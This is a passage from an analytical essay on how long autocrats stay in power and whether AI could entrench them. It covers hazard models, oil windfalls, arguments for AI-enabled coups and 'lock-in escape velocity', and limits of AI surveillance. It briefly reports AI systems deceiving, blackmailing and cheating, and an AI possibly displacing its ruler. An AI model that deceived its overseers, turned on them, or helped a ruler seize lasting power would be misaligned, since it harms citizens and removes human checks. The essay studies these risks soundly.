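Most of the fall remains after these controls, which is some evidence against selection. But the controls cover only what researchers can measure across many countries and more than a century. They don't include the loyalty of the officer corps or the ruler's skill at detecting plots, which are probably among the things that matter most. Brausmann and Grieg fit shared frailty models for regions, countries and leaders, but they used them to check the effect of oil discoveries, not to test whether p stayed below 1.

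*Oil and the duration of dictatorships* (Crespo Cuaresma, Oberhofer and Raschky, 2008) found a different result for 77 dictators who held power between 1980 and 2004. With controls, the estimate of p was 1.084, and a constant hazard fit the data best. The standard error was 0.089, so p could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.9 to 1.3, but not low enough to match the steep decline in the hazard that Brausmann and Grieg found.

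The two studies control for many of the same things, including how long leaders in the country usually last, so the controls probably aren't the main reason they disagree. A more likely reason is that Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues also counted natural deaths as failures. A falling risk of removal and a rising risk of death could add up to a roughly constant total. Their sample is also small and covers only 25 years, and many of the dictators in it had taken power long before the data began.

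The fall in forced removals seems to persist after accounting for the differences that researchers have measured, but none of these studies rules out the possibility that unmeasured differences explain it.

### Windfalls that rulers did not choose

If an outside event strengthens some rulers at random, researchers can compare them with others without worrying as much about who was strong to begin with. Large oil and gas discoveries come close to this. A ruler can encourage companies to explore, but can't choose to find a giant field in a particular year.

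Brausmann and Grieg studied discoveries of fields containing the equivalent of at least 500 million barrels of oil, which 79 of their 527 autocrats made. They estimate that a discovery reduces the hazard of forced removal by 30–50%. They also calculate that it more than doubles the remaining time until removal. A ruler who would have fallen in year ten but finds oil in year five could then expect to last until about the middle of year sixteen. That estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level.

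Brausmann and Grieg counted a discovery only from the year it happened. This avoids the timing problem in Maboudi and colleagues' study of term limits, which counted years survived before the change as evidence of its effect. Brausmann and Grieg also ran the analysis as if each discovery had happened five years earlier, and found no effect. If oil companies had been attracted to stable rulers, those rulers should have looked safer before the discovery. Controlling for the number of exploratory wells didn't weaken the result. The evidence is weaker for a country's first discovery, which may be the hardest to predict. The estimated reduction in the risk of losing power was still about 30–40%, but there were too few cases for it to be statistically significant.

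Oil discoveries seem to help leaders stay in power mainly by discouraging coup attempts. Coup attempts occurred in 4.9% of the years in which a leader had made no discovery and 2.6% of the years in which a leader had made one. About 39% of attempts succeeded against leaders without a discovery and 22% against leaders with one, but the second figure is based on only 23 attempts and the difference was not statistically significant. In Brausmann and Grieg's model, potential plotters receive a share of the oil revenue, and a large discovery gives them a reason to keep collecting that share for longer before they try to seize all of it.

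Oil appears to protect rulers from being overthrown, but it may not keep them in office much longer overall. When Brausmann and Grieg counted every way of leaving office, including regular ones, oil discoveries had no detectable effect on the risk of losing office (a hazard ratio of 1.05, with a wide margin of error).

The study counts against the most extreme version of the selection argument, in which a ruler's risk of losing power is fixed on the day they take it, because new oil wealth can change that risk later. But the study doesn't show that time in power makes rulers safer. A ruler who finds oil in their second year gets the protection that year. The study compares rulers who have served equally long, one with new oil wealth and one without, so time in power can't explain the difference between them.

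Time in office could still matter indirectly, because a ruler who stays longer has more chances of a windfall. The average risk of losing power would then fall over time partly because long-serving rulers had received more windfalls. Those rulers would actually be safer, but unlike Svolik's theory, this explanation doesn't require them to use power to gain more power.

Brausmann and Grieg also tested whether the timing of a discovery matters. Discoveries in a ruler's first three years cut the hazard of losing power by 67%, while later ones cut it by an estimated 30%, which was not statistically significant. This pattern fits their model, in which an early windfall helps most, but the margins of error are wide enough that the gap could easily be due to chance. They also found no significant trend in a separate test using the exact year of discovery.

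Studies of world oil prices, another shock that most rulers don't control, have less consistent results. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues found that higher prices shortened dictators' tenures, perhaps because they made power more valuable to rivals. But the estimate fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant in a simpler model with more dictators, and Brausmann and Grieg found that prices had little effect. New wealth can strengthen a ruler, but it can also give others more reason to take the ruler's place.

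### Risk that rises with time

Because the most vulnerable tend to leave first, selection can only lower a group's hazard over time. A rising hazard is therefore strong evidence that individuals' own risk is changing over time. Francois and colleagues collected the names and posts of cabinet members in 15 African countries between 1960 and 2004. In most of these countries, they found that a minister's chance of being dismissed by the same leader increased with time in the cabinet, typically by about 50% between the first year and the fifth. In some countries it later dropped.

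Their explanation is that ministers gradually acquire the connections they would need to stage a coup, and leaders dismiss them before they become too dangerous. In the model, each minister's ability to stage a coup grows by a random amount every year until it reaches a threshold. The estimated growth was fast in Congo under Mobutu Sese Seko, who changed his ministers constantly. A minister there would reach the threshold in less than two years on average, compared with about three years in Cameroon.

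A minister able to stage a coup may still prefer to stay loyal. New rulers are fragile, so a successful plotter would exchange a fairly secure post for a dangerous one. Ministers' posts also become more valuable to them as they gain experience. In some cases, ministers eventually reach what Francois and colleagues call the safe date, after which they would not attempt a coup even if they could. The leader then has no reason to dismiss them, so the risk of dismissal eventually drops in some countries.

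Francois and colleagues considered whether leaders were instead simply dismissing incompetent ministers. If incompetence showed quickly, a minister's risk of dismissal should be highest at first and then fall. Versions of the model that added this early risk fitted the data significantly worse. A third of the ministers serving at the start of a leader's rule had been in a cabinet before, which would be surprising if leaders dismissed people mainly for proven incompetence.

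Leaders' risk of losing power, by contrast, falls over time, but the study explains this pattern much less fully. Francois and colleagues assume that new leaders are fragile and estimate from the data that the fragility takes 15 years to fade. Together with a constant 5% annual risk from causes such as ill health, their figures imply a total risk of about 18% in a leader's first year, 11% in the fifth, 7% in the tenth and 5% from the fifteenth onwards. This decline doesn't result from anything leaders do in the model. They prevent every coup they can foresee from the first day, so they don't get better at it. The causes of the early danger lie outside the model and could include foreign intervention, shifting alliances or a weak power base.

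The evidence that leaders' risk of losing power falls over time is also more vulnerable to selection than the evidence about ministers. Francois and colleagues analysed ministers country by country because, as they point out, pooling cases with different constant risks necessarily produces a falling overall risk. They pooled the leaders because each country had too few to analyse separately. The 15 years may therefore reflect how long a typical leader takes to consolidate power, or how long it takes for weak leaders to lose power.

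Leaders' own risk can rise too, but usually much later. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues found that the raw hazard for dictators in oil-producing countries fell after year nine and began to rise again after about year 21. The rise came sooner for dictators without oil. They attribute the rise to natural deaths among older rulers, so it is not good evidence that long rule weakens a ruler politically.

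### What depends on the answer

The effect of a new technology on rulers depends on why long-serving rulers are less likely to lose power. If the only reason is that weak rulers fall early, rulers don't consolidate power over time, so a tool couldn't speed up consolidation. A tool that strengthens every ruler would lower their risk from the first day, which is a level effect. If rulers instead become more secure the longer they hold power, a tool could help them consolidate faster, which is a slope effect.

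The table compares two invented cases. In the first, the rulers are the weak and strong ones from the start of this section, and a tool halves everyone's risk. In the second, all rulers are identical and start with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. A tool makes it fall by a fifth instead.

| | Chance of falling in year 1 | Chance of reaching year 10 | Chance of reaching year 20 from year 10 |
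|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, no tool | 22.5% | 30% | 59% |
| Selection, every ruler's risk halved | 11.3% | 44% | 70% |
| Time protects, no tool | 20% | 25% | 63% |
| Time protects, faster consolidation | 20% | 39% | 91% |

The tools increase the chance of reaching year ten by about the same amount whether they speed up consolidation or have a level effect. Faster consolidation does not protect a ruler in the first year, but it makes one who has lasted ten years very hard to remove. A level effect gives new rulers substantial protection immediately, which may also make seizing power more attractive. When Francois and colleagues shortened the fragile early period in their model, coups became more tempting and leaders dismissed their ministers sooner.

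Selection also makes the two effects harder to tell apart. In the first case, the tool halves every ruler's risk in every year, but after ten years it reduces the group's hazard only from 5.3% to 4.6%, because it has kept more weak rulers in office and they raise the average. A researcher who compared long-serving rulers with and without the tool might conclude that its benefits fade with time, even though they are constant. Selection could also hide a real slope effect, because a tool that made each ruler safer with each year in office would also leave more weak rulers among the survivors.

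## The case that AI would close off the ways rulers fall

Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy running. Rulers have often fallen because enough of these people refused. Several writers on AI argue that sufficiently capable machines could do all of this work, so a ruler would no longer need people's cooperation.

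Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. Most of the report is about how a small group might seize power, but it starts from a point about keeping power: even dictators rely on others, and this dependence spreads power through society. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that supporters can abandon or overthrow a dictator who dissatisfies them. In Svolik's model, the supporters' threat to rebel is what restrains the dictator.

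### What refusal can do

Refusal to follow orders can stop a ruler almost immediately, as it did in Romania in 1989, when the army would no longer use force against protesters. Davidson and colleagues think people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history.

Refusal to cooperate can also end a regime slowly. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed power back to a more democratic government because discontent was so widespread. The regime had the army, but it needed the rest of society to cooperate for the country to function well. Davidson thinks a regime with sufficiently powerful AI might be able to replace the people who wouldn't cooperate.

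Rulers also need people to produce taxable wealth. Davidson and colleagues argue that a government that gets its revenue from AI companies, like one that gets it from oil, has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous. The evidence that oil discoveries protect autocrats gives this comparison some support. But in Brausmann and Grieg's model, the ruler still needs allies and shares the oil money with them to keep them loyal, whereas the argument about AI is that rulers would no longer need allies.

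### How replacement would protect a ruler

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, public administration and weapons development, and that can control robots able to do the work of soldiers and labourers. They expect competition to push armies and companies to automate, and governments to automate to save money, improve services or give leaders more loyal staff. A leader has to win and keep the loyalty of a human workforce, but might be able to have AI systems built to obey one person.

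Strikes and civil disobedience would then be much less effective, because machines could do the strikers' work. The ruler could later replace even the allies who helped them take power. Davidson and colleagues conclude that this could give a ruler an "unprecedentedly stable and unaccountable grip on power".

Replacing the allies would matter most for a ruler's tenure, since coups are the main cause of forced exits in Svolik's count. Coups, popular uprisings and public pressure to democratise together account for 88% of them. If AI eliminated all three and left assassination and foreign intervention as they were, a ruler's chance of getting from year 10 to year 20 would rise from 14% to 79% on the flat curve used earlier. This estimate assumes complete replacement and leaves out natural deaths.

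Whether the protection would grow with time in office depends on whether the ruler takes over a state with an obedient automated army or has to build that army. An existing army would protect the ruler from the first day, which is a level effect, while building one would add protection gradually, which is a slope effect. Replacing each general or ministry with AI would also be a power grab of the kind Svolik describes, made while the people losing their posts could still resist. The transition could be the most dangerous part of the ruler's tenure.

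That danger would be smaller for rulers who were already secure. Davidson told AXRP that countries such as China and Russia face a very large risk of a leader using AI to remove the remaining checks on their power, because leaders there have already completed "the first half or more" of the steps. If Davidson is right, selection effects will make it harder to tell whether automating their forces keeps autocrats in power. Autocrats with automated forces may last longer than others partly because only secure autocrats managed to automate.

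### Amodei's version

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that autocracies today need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits on how inhumane they are willing to be. An autocracy that used AI would not face those limits, he writes, and its citizens might find it extremely difficult to reform or overthrow.

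Amodei means something specific by "powerful AI": a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work on its own for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. It has no body, but it can operate robots and other equipment through a computer. He worries about four uses of it in particular:

- armed drones that could suppress dissent without soldiers
- surveillance that could find pockets of disloyalty before they grow
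- personalised propaganda that could change what people want
- strategic advice to the ruler, from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck"

Only the drones directly replace people who might refuse an order. Surveillance and propaganda make people less able to organise a refusal or less likely to want to, so Amodei's case doesn't depend entirely on replacing people. A ruler with a human army might still gain from better surveillance, and a ruler with an automated army might not need propaganda.

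Amodei also worries that citizens, mainly in democracies, will lose economic leverage. He argues that if the economy no longer needs most of the population, governments lose one of their main reasons to listen to ordinary citizens.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Neither of these arguments explains how a few years in power would turn into many. The philosopher William MacAskill comes closest in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), with his idea of "lock-in escape velocity". Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely.

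MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can entrench themselves well enough that they will very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will stay for another twenty, then use the twenty to develop the means to stay for another forty, and so on. They never need a plan for ruling indefinitely, because at each stage they only have to secure the next one.

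A group could also deepen its control in stages, first making sure it stays in office and only later fixing particular laws in place. MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control, as long as the group holds power until that technology arrives. He thinks it is probably already possible to reach this point, which he calls "escape velocity", given how soon he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match skilled people across a wide range of intellectual work.

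This is a strong claim about a slope effect. To see how strong, suppose "very likely" means a 90% chance at each stage. The table compares three versions: one where the yearly risk never changes, one where every stage has a 90% chance of success, and one where the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves with each new stage.

| Years in power | Same yearly risk throughout | 90% chance at every stage | Chance of failure halves at each stage |
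|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 30 | 73% | 81% | 86% |
| 70 | 48% | 73% | 83% |
| 150 | 21% | 66% | 82% |
| 310 | 4% | 59% | 82% |

If the leaders have a 90% chance of keeping power at every stage, their yearly risk of losing it roughly halves from one stage to the next, because the same 10% risk covers a period twice as long. They do much better than under a constant yearly risk, but they are not locked in. Their chance of still holding power falls to about 35% after ten stages (roughly 10,000 years) and eventually approaches zero. If the chance of failure instead halves at each stage, their chance of holding power levels off at about 81%.

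Indefinite lock-in therefore requires the hazard to fall fast enough that all the future risk adds up to a finite amount. On the Weibull curves used earlier, the total risk by time t is (λt)^p, which grows without limit for any p above zero, so every ruler eventually falls.

MacAskill expects such a steep decline because the usual sources of upheaval could run out. A world government would have no foreign rivals, AI could prevent rebellion and help leaders avoid mistakes, and new inventions would stop disrupting the political order once society had discovered nearly everything it could. AI-run institutions or longer lives could also remove the limit that death places on a ruler's plans. But if any constant risk remained, however small, the leaders would eventually fall.

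A ruler's chances over a few decades depend more on the first stage than on the limit. MacAskill starts with leaders who will very probably last ten years, but few new rulers in the historical data were that secure. He explains how a secure group might become permanent, but says much less about how an ordinary new ruler would become secure.

### Whether AI could do all the work

All three arguments assume that AI can replace people in a very wide range of jobs, including physical ones. Current systems can't, though they do a large share of some office work. Amodei reported in January that some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over almost all their programming to AI, but he also described the drones used in the war in Ukraine as not yet fully autonomous. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues wrote that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks.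 AI has improved quickly since then, especially at work done on a computer, but no government can yet run its army, police and economy without people.

The main objection is that AI may be unable to do some jobs for a long time, and a ruler would still depend on the people who did them. If an army had robot infantry but human mechanics, the mechanics could still refuse orders. Davidson himself told AXRP that it is a simplification to imagine robots replacing soldiers one for one. He expects hundreds of different AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, and isn't sure that anyone could put such a complicated force under one group's control.

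Amodei's reply is that slow adoption only buys time. He points out that AI companies have usually fixed their models' weaknesses quickly, often within months, and he expects AI to speed up the development of robots. Davidson and colleagues make a different point, that automation can weaken checks on a ruler well before it is complete. Replacing the staff of an electoral commission, for instance, could remove an important check even if the army remained human. That seems right, but a ruler in that position would still have to worry about the army, which has been the greater danger to most autocrats. (Whether machines can replace soldiers in practice is a separate question, which depends on evidence about the weapons themselves.)

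### Whether AI would obey

The argument also requires AI that reliably does what the ruler wants, and current systems don't meet this requirement either. Amodei writes that there is ample evidence that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, and lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours researchers have seen. A ruler who replaced unreliable generals with such systems might still be unable to count on orders being followed.

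Davidson and colleagues reply that the danger exists whether or not developers solve this problem. A ruler would be unwise to give control of an army to an AI system known to be disloyal, but might do so if he or she wrongly believed it was loyal. Davidson told AXRP that the AI could then displace the ruler. The reply is a good one if the worry is that citizens will lose control of their government, because they would lose it in either case. It is weaker on the question of how long rulers last, because the ruler would escape the threat from human allies but face a new one from the AI.

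AI might also obey someone other than the ruler. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. It tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, California Law Review). This applies even if Anthropic makes the request. If developers could make such refusals dependable, AI would restore some of the check on rulers that was lost when machines replaced people.

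Davidson and colleagues want such rules but doubt that developers can easily write ones that still work under pressure. Laws and orders can conflict, a head of state has real authority over the armed forces, and a government may rush systems into service during a crisis. An autocrat could also choose another supplier. Davidson said on AXRP that refusing to sell AI to autocracies may only delay the problem, because he expects China to develop powerful systems and sell access to them.

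If a ruler obtained a loyal system, its loyalty might last longer than a person's. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could store a copy of a loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Rulers have never been able to do this with officers, who can become ambitious or lose faith. But any hidden flaw in the stored model would also appear in every replacement.

### Whether opponents would have AI too

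The third assumption is that nobody who opposes the ruler has AI as good as the ruler's. This isn't true globally today, because no government has exclusive access to the best AI. According to Davidson and colleagues, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a prominent test of scientific reasoning by April 2025. The same three companies now make the strongest public models, and China also has capable developers.

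Opponents inside the country could use AI as well. For *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex put Amodei's claim to Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, two political scientists who study Chinese censorship. Roberts agreed that AI might make autocrats less reliant on human agents whose interests differ from their own. But she said that activists could use the same technology to fight back, and that citizens would learn to avoid whatever the government was watching for. Pan argued that no new technology favours governments or citizens in advance.

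Amodei accepts that defences are possible but thinks they would need comparably powerful AI, which people under a dictatorship probably wouldn't have. Even if several countries had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each government could still use it to repress its own people. Roberts's account of China gives this some support, because the government can block foreign models such as ChatGPT and control the domestic ones that most people use.

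Davidson suggests that a ruler may not even need better AI than rivals have. He told AXRP that what matters is who decides how the state's own systems behave. An opponent's AI might produce excellent advice, but the opponent couldn't install it in the government's robots or give it an official's legal authority. This is probably the best reply to the objection about rivals, because a head of state controls government equipment from the start. The reply works only if the equipment can replace people and obeys reliably, so it depends more heavily on the other two assumptions.

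Rivals are a greater problem for MacAskill's argument, which covers much longer periods. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary of the paper, objected that several AI institutions with conflicting values might fight until one destroyed the others. MacAskill allows for a world without a single dominant power. He thinks countries might bind themselves with AI-enforced treaties, or that defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anybody else. He acknowledges that new weapons have ended such advantages in the past.

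### What is possible and what is likely

Most of these claims are about what AI could make possible. Amodei writes that nothing in his essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", although he says that an AI-enabled totalitarian state may be the default outcome in China. Davidson told AXRP that the chance of someone using AI to seize power in the United States is about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". His estimate doesn't cover how long the new ruler would last.

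MacAskill comes closest to a forecast. He thinks events within our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have extremely lasting effects, though he says he is not very confident. He puts the chance that AI will begin rapidly accelerating its own development within ten years at more than one in three. His paper also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. Both figures concern when the technology might arrive, and neither estimates the chance that a ruler who had it would stay in power for decades.

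For that step, MacAskill relies mainly on motive. Rulers have often tried to entrench themselves, and staying in power longer helps them protect whatever they value. This is a good reason to expect them to try, but such attempts have often failed. One of his examples is Pol Pot, who reportedly told the Khmer Rouge in 1978 to purify the party and the army after consolidating his power. A Vietnamese invasion drove him from government in January 1979.

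## The case that AI leaves rulers exposed

Amodei worries about surveillance that could find pockets of disloyalty before they grow. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt that any system can reliably pick out future opponents among millions of people whom nobody yet suspects. They do accept that AI helps a government recognise people it already knows, filter predictable content and sort leads for human analysts.

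### The calibration dilemma

A system that predicts disloyalty gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the score above which the police act. If the threshold is low, the police punish many innocent people, who may then turn against the government, but raising it means they miss more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better software can't remove it, because real opponents are rare.

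In their example, a 99% accurate system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If the system classifies 99% of threats and 99% of innocents correctly, it flags about ten threats and about 10,000 innocents, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. The police can ignore the alerts, which makes the system useless, or pursue them all and anger thousands of people who have done nothing.

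Security agencies face the same problem when they use lie detectors to look for spies among their own staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of 10,000 employees, 20 of whom are serious security violators. A test set to catch 16 of the 20 would also flag about 1,600 innocent employees, even if it were more accurate than the polygraph is likely to be.

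The Council uses a simple model in which the scores of guilty and innocent people form two bell curves of equal width. The table applies that model to Anastasopoulos and Lian's million people. It compares their 99% accurate system with one as accurate as the test in the Council's example.

| Threats caught, out of ten | Innocents flagged, 99% accurate system | Innocents flagged, system as accurate as the Council's test |
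|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 10,000 | 700,000 |
| 8 | 70 | 170,000 |
| 5 | 2 | 35,000 |

A ruler with the 99% accurate system could raise the threshold, let two of the ten threats go, and reduce the number of innocents from 10,000 to about 70. The dilemma is therefore much milder than the example suggests if a system really is that accurate. With the less accurate system, a ruler who wanted to catch even half the threats would have to flag 35,000 innocents. The 99% figure is hypothetical, and disloyalty is probably much harder to detect than that. (The smallest numbers in the table also depend on the far ends of the bell curves, where the model is least reliable.)

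### Whether a second check solves the problem

The police can run a second check on everyone the system flags before arresting anyone. If that check is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it would clear 99% of the 10,000 innocent people, leaving about 100, and would still catch 9.8 of the ten threats. A third such check would leave about one innocent person. Doctors screen for cancer in a similar way, with a cheap test for everyone and a biopsy for those who test positive.

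Anastasopoulos and Lian consider human review, but they expect alerts to come in faster than analysts can handle them. Whether they are right depends on how independent the checks are and how many resources each one takes.

If both checks use AI, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

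Several copies of one model are little better than a single copy. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, because the correlation between their errors was 0.68. If the errors of the two surveillance checks were that closely correlated, about 6,800 innocent people would remain instead of 100. Even a correlation of 0.1 would leave about 1,100. None of these studies tested surveillance, but they suggest that asking another model to read the same messages would clear few people. A check based on different evidence, such as bank records, should do better.

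AI has a clearer effect on the cost of follow-up. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they knew and removed names and links from their profiles. AI agents then searched the web and correctly identified 67% of them, and about nine in ten of the agents' guesses were right. Each search took minutes and cost $1 to $4. At that price, following up all 10,000 innocent people who were flagged would cost at most $40,000. A human investigator might need hours for each person, and at five hours each, the same work would occupy 25 investigators for a year.

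The argument about backlash is also weaker if police can follow up leads with little effort. Innocent people have little reason to resent an investigation they never hear about, so the political risk depends on how many of them the police go on to punish.

However, identifying who wrote a post is close to the kind of task that Anastasopoulos and Lian agree AI can do, because there is a right answer that an agent can often check against public records. No such record exists for disloyalty, especially if the person hasn't yet acted on it.

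Lermen and colleagues also extrapolate from their test that, even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, their method would find at least 9% of true matches, with 90% of its guesses correct. It would do this by declining to guess in doubtful cases. The result seems to answer the argument about rarity, but that precision allows only about one false match per million profiles without a match, and their test included just 5,000 such profiles. Even if the extrapolation holds, a ruler would still miss up to 91% of the targets.

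The argument about rarity is weakest for coups, the main cause of forced exits, because few people in any country are in a position to lead one. If five of 500 senior officers and officials were plotting, the 99% accurate system would flag those five and about five innocent colleagues. A ruler could easily investigate all ten, though plotters may hide their intentions better than ordinary critics do, and wrongly accusing a general is more dangerous than wrongly accusing a student.

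### Adaptation, distorted data and bluff

Anastasopoulos and Lian also make arguments that don't depend on the arithmetic. A model is trained on past behaviour, but people change their behaviour once they know what the authorities are looking for. They use coded language, leave their phones at home or stop posting in public. In November 2022, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words for a filter to detect.

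Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to have the advantage at first, because advanced systems require money and central coordination, and citizens to catch up as they learn how the systems work. If they are right, a surveillance system would protect a ruler most when it was new and less each year after that.

But governments can adapt too. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines AI personas that build a posting history over several months and then join the private chat groups where organisers plan protests. The scenario is hypothetical, but it suggests that private channels may not stay safe. Anastasopoulos and Lian support their view with examples of people adapting, such as the umbrellas and laser pointers that Hong Kong protesters used against cameras, but these examples don't show that people adapt faster than the state.

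The data can also mislead the ruler. Local officials have reason to hide unrest when they must show stability and to exaggerate it when they must show vigilance. An AI system trained on their reports would reproduce these distortions and make them look precise.

AI might instead help rulers get around dishonest officials. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, points out that an AI system could detect a change in an official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats to use AI to root out officials who delay, leak or refuse to cooperate. This seems plausible where the ruler can get data that officials don't control, such as bank records. AI would help less where the ruler depends on officials' own reports, such as those on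 local unrest.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that much of AI's power over citizens is a "panopticon bluff", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time, so all of them would behave as if they were being watched. A government with a reputation for seeing everything gets more obedience than its technology could enforce. But citizens who pretend to be loyal also hide their grievances from the ruler, and the fear can disappear quickly once people see the system fail. The National Research Council makes a similar point about polygraphs, which would deter fewer people if everyone knew that nobody failed them. It also found little scientific evidence about what makes polygraphs a deterrent, so it is hard to say how fragile the bluff is.

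A surveillance network can also help an enemy track a ruler. Israel reportedly spent years hacking Tehran's traffic cameras to track Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, before killing him in an airstrike on 28 February 2026. The Week (2026) notes that the Iranian state used the same cameras to identify protesters. According to Lawfare, one camera showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked in Khamenei's compound. Few rulers have an enemy both able and willing to do this.

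### Health codes and the end of zero-Covid

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's response to Covid-19. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could stop them from travelling, entering public places or leaving home. Some people received red codes by mistake and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

Officials also used the codes for political purposes. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province stopped withdrawals, and depositors began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. Sixth Tone reports that officials turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red, although only 446 of them were in the city. The local authorities punished four officials and a data company executive, according to Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China’s Health Code System* (2022), but depositors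 were still getting red codes the following month.

The Henan case works better as evidence for the argument about bluff, because millions of people could see that officials were able to turn a health measure against protesters. It is not an example of the calibration dilemma, because the officials knew whom they wanted to stop and gave them red codes on purpose.

Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for when a government tightens control, provokes a backlash and suddenly loosens again. The main example is the abrupt end of China's zero-Covid policy. *The A4 Movement* (Thornton, 2023) describes how protests against lockdowns reached 21 provinces and more than 200 campuses in late November 2022. On 7 December, the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of Covid restrictions since the pandemic began.

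Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, gives the protests a smaller role. The Omicron variant was spreading despite the controls, local governments were running short of money, and Xi Jinping had less political reason to keep the policy once the party congress ended in October. The leadership had already relaxed some rules on 10 November, before the nationwide protests. Pei concludes that the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. Thornton agrees that they were not the primary cause. A former editor of a party newspaper, cited in the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, considers them a major factor. Pei's account fits the timing better. It also makes the episode a weak test of the calibration dilemma, because the controls were meant to find infections rather than disloyalty, and they failed largely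 because the virus spread too fast.

The episode gives stronger support to the argument about officials. Thornton notes that by May 2022 the party had disciplined more than 4,000 local officials over outbreaks. When the central government eased the rules in November, several cities with rising cases went back to strict lockdowns anyway. The published data also became useless as a guide to the outbreak. Pei points out that the health commission reported only 4,128 cases on 23 December, the day it later identified as the peak of a wave that may have infected 80% of the population. The leadership may have known more than it published.

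The party survived all this. It dropped the policy, detained or put pressure on some of the protesters, and suppressed discussion of the protests. Pei thinks the protests never posed an imminent threat to its rule. *The Rally Effect of the COVID-19 Pandemic and the White Paper Movement* draws on eight waves of a national survey and finds that trust in the central government rose early in the pandemic and fell back only to its pre-pandemic level after the Shanghai lockdown in the spring of 2022.

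Surviving one crisis doesn't prove that a ruler is safe, since even a ruler with a 10% chance of losing power in a given year will usually keep it. The episode supports the conclusion that extensive monitoring did not prevent a serious mistake or nationwide protests, but not that surveillance made the party less secure. The government's ability to abandon a failing policy within days and then pursue the protesters could even be a sign of strength.

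Anastasopoulos and Lian's account of Iran raises the same difficulty. They point out that street cameras didn't stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026, but they also say the regime survived through extreme violence. A ruler who fails to predict protests can therefore still survive them if the security forces are willing to shoot protesters.

### A shortcut for aspiring autocrats

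Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), think the effect of AI depends on how established an autocracy is. In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, they argue that AI has not given consolidated autocracies total control. China built its digital tools on top of neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations that already reached deep into everyday life, and public dissent has continued to rise.

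Aspiring autocrats usually have no such network. Carrozza and colleagues argue that they can now buy much of the technology as a ready-made package, often sold as a "safe city", instead of spending decades building it. They mention that Myanmar's military junta and more democratic governments in Sri Lanka, Indonesia and the Philippines have shown interest in such tools. They conclude that AI helps governments that are becoming autocratic more than it hinders them. This conclusion is a judgement, because they don't compare how long rulers with and without these packages stayed in power.

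If they are right, AI would help rulers most when those rulers are weakest, which could lengthen many tenures without any compounding. On the falling hazard curve used earlier, a surveillance package that halved a ruler's risk for the first three years and made no difference after that would raise the chance of reaching year ten from 27% to 37%. A ruler who got there would still have a 51% chance of reaching year twenty. The hazard would fall less steeply over time because the package would remove some of the early danger. There would be more long-serving autocrats, but they would be no safer than those of today. If selection explains part of the original decline in hazard, they would be slightly less safe on average, because more of them would be weak.

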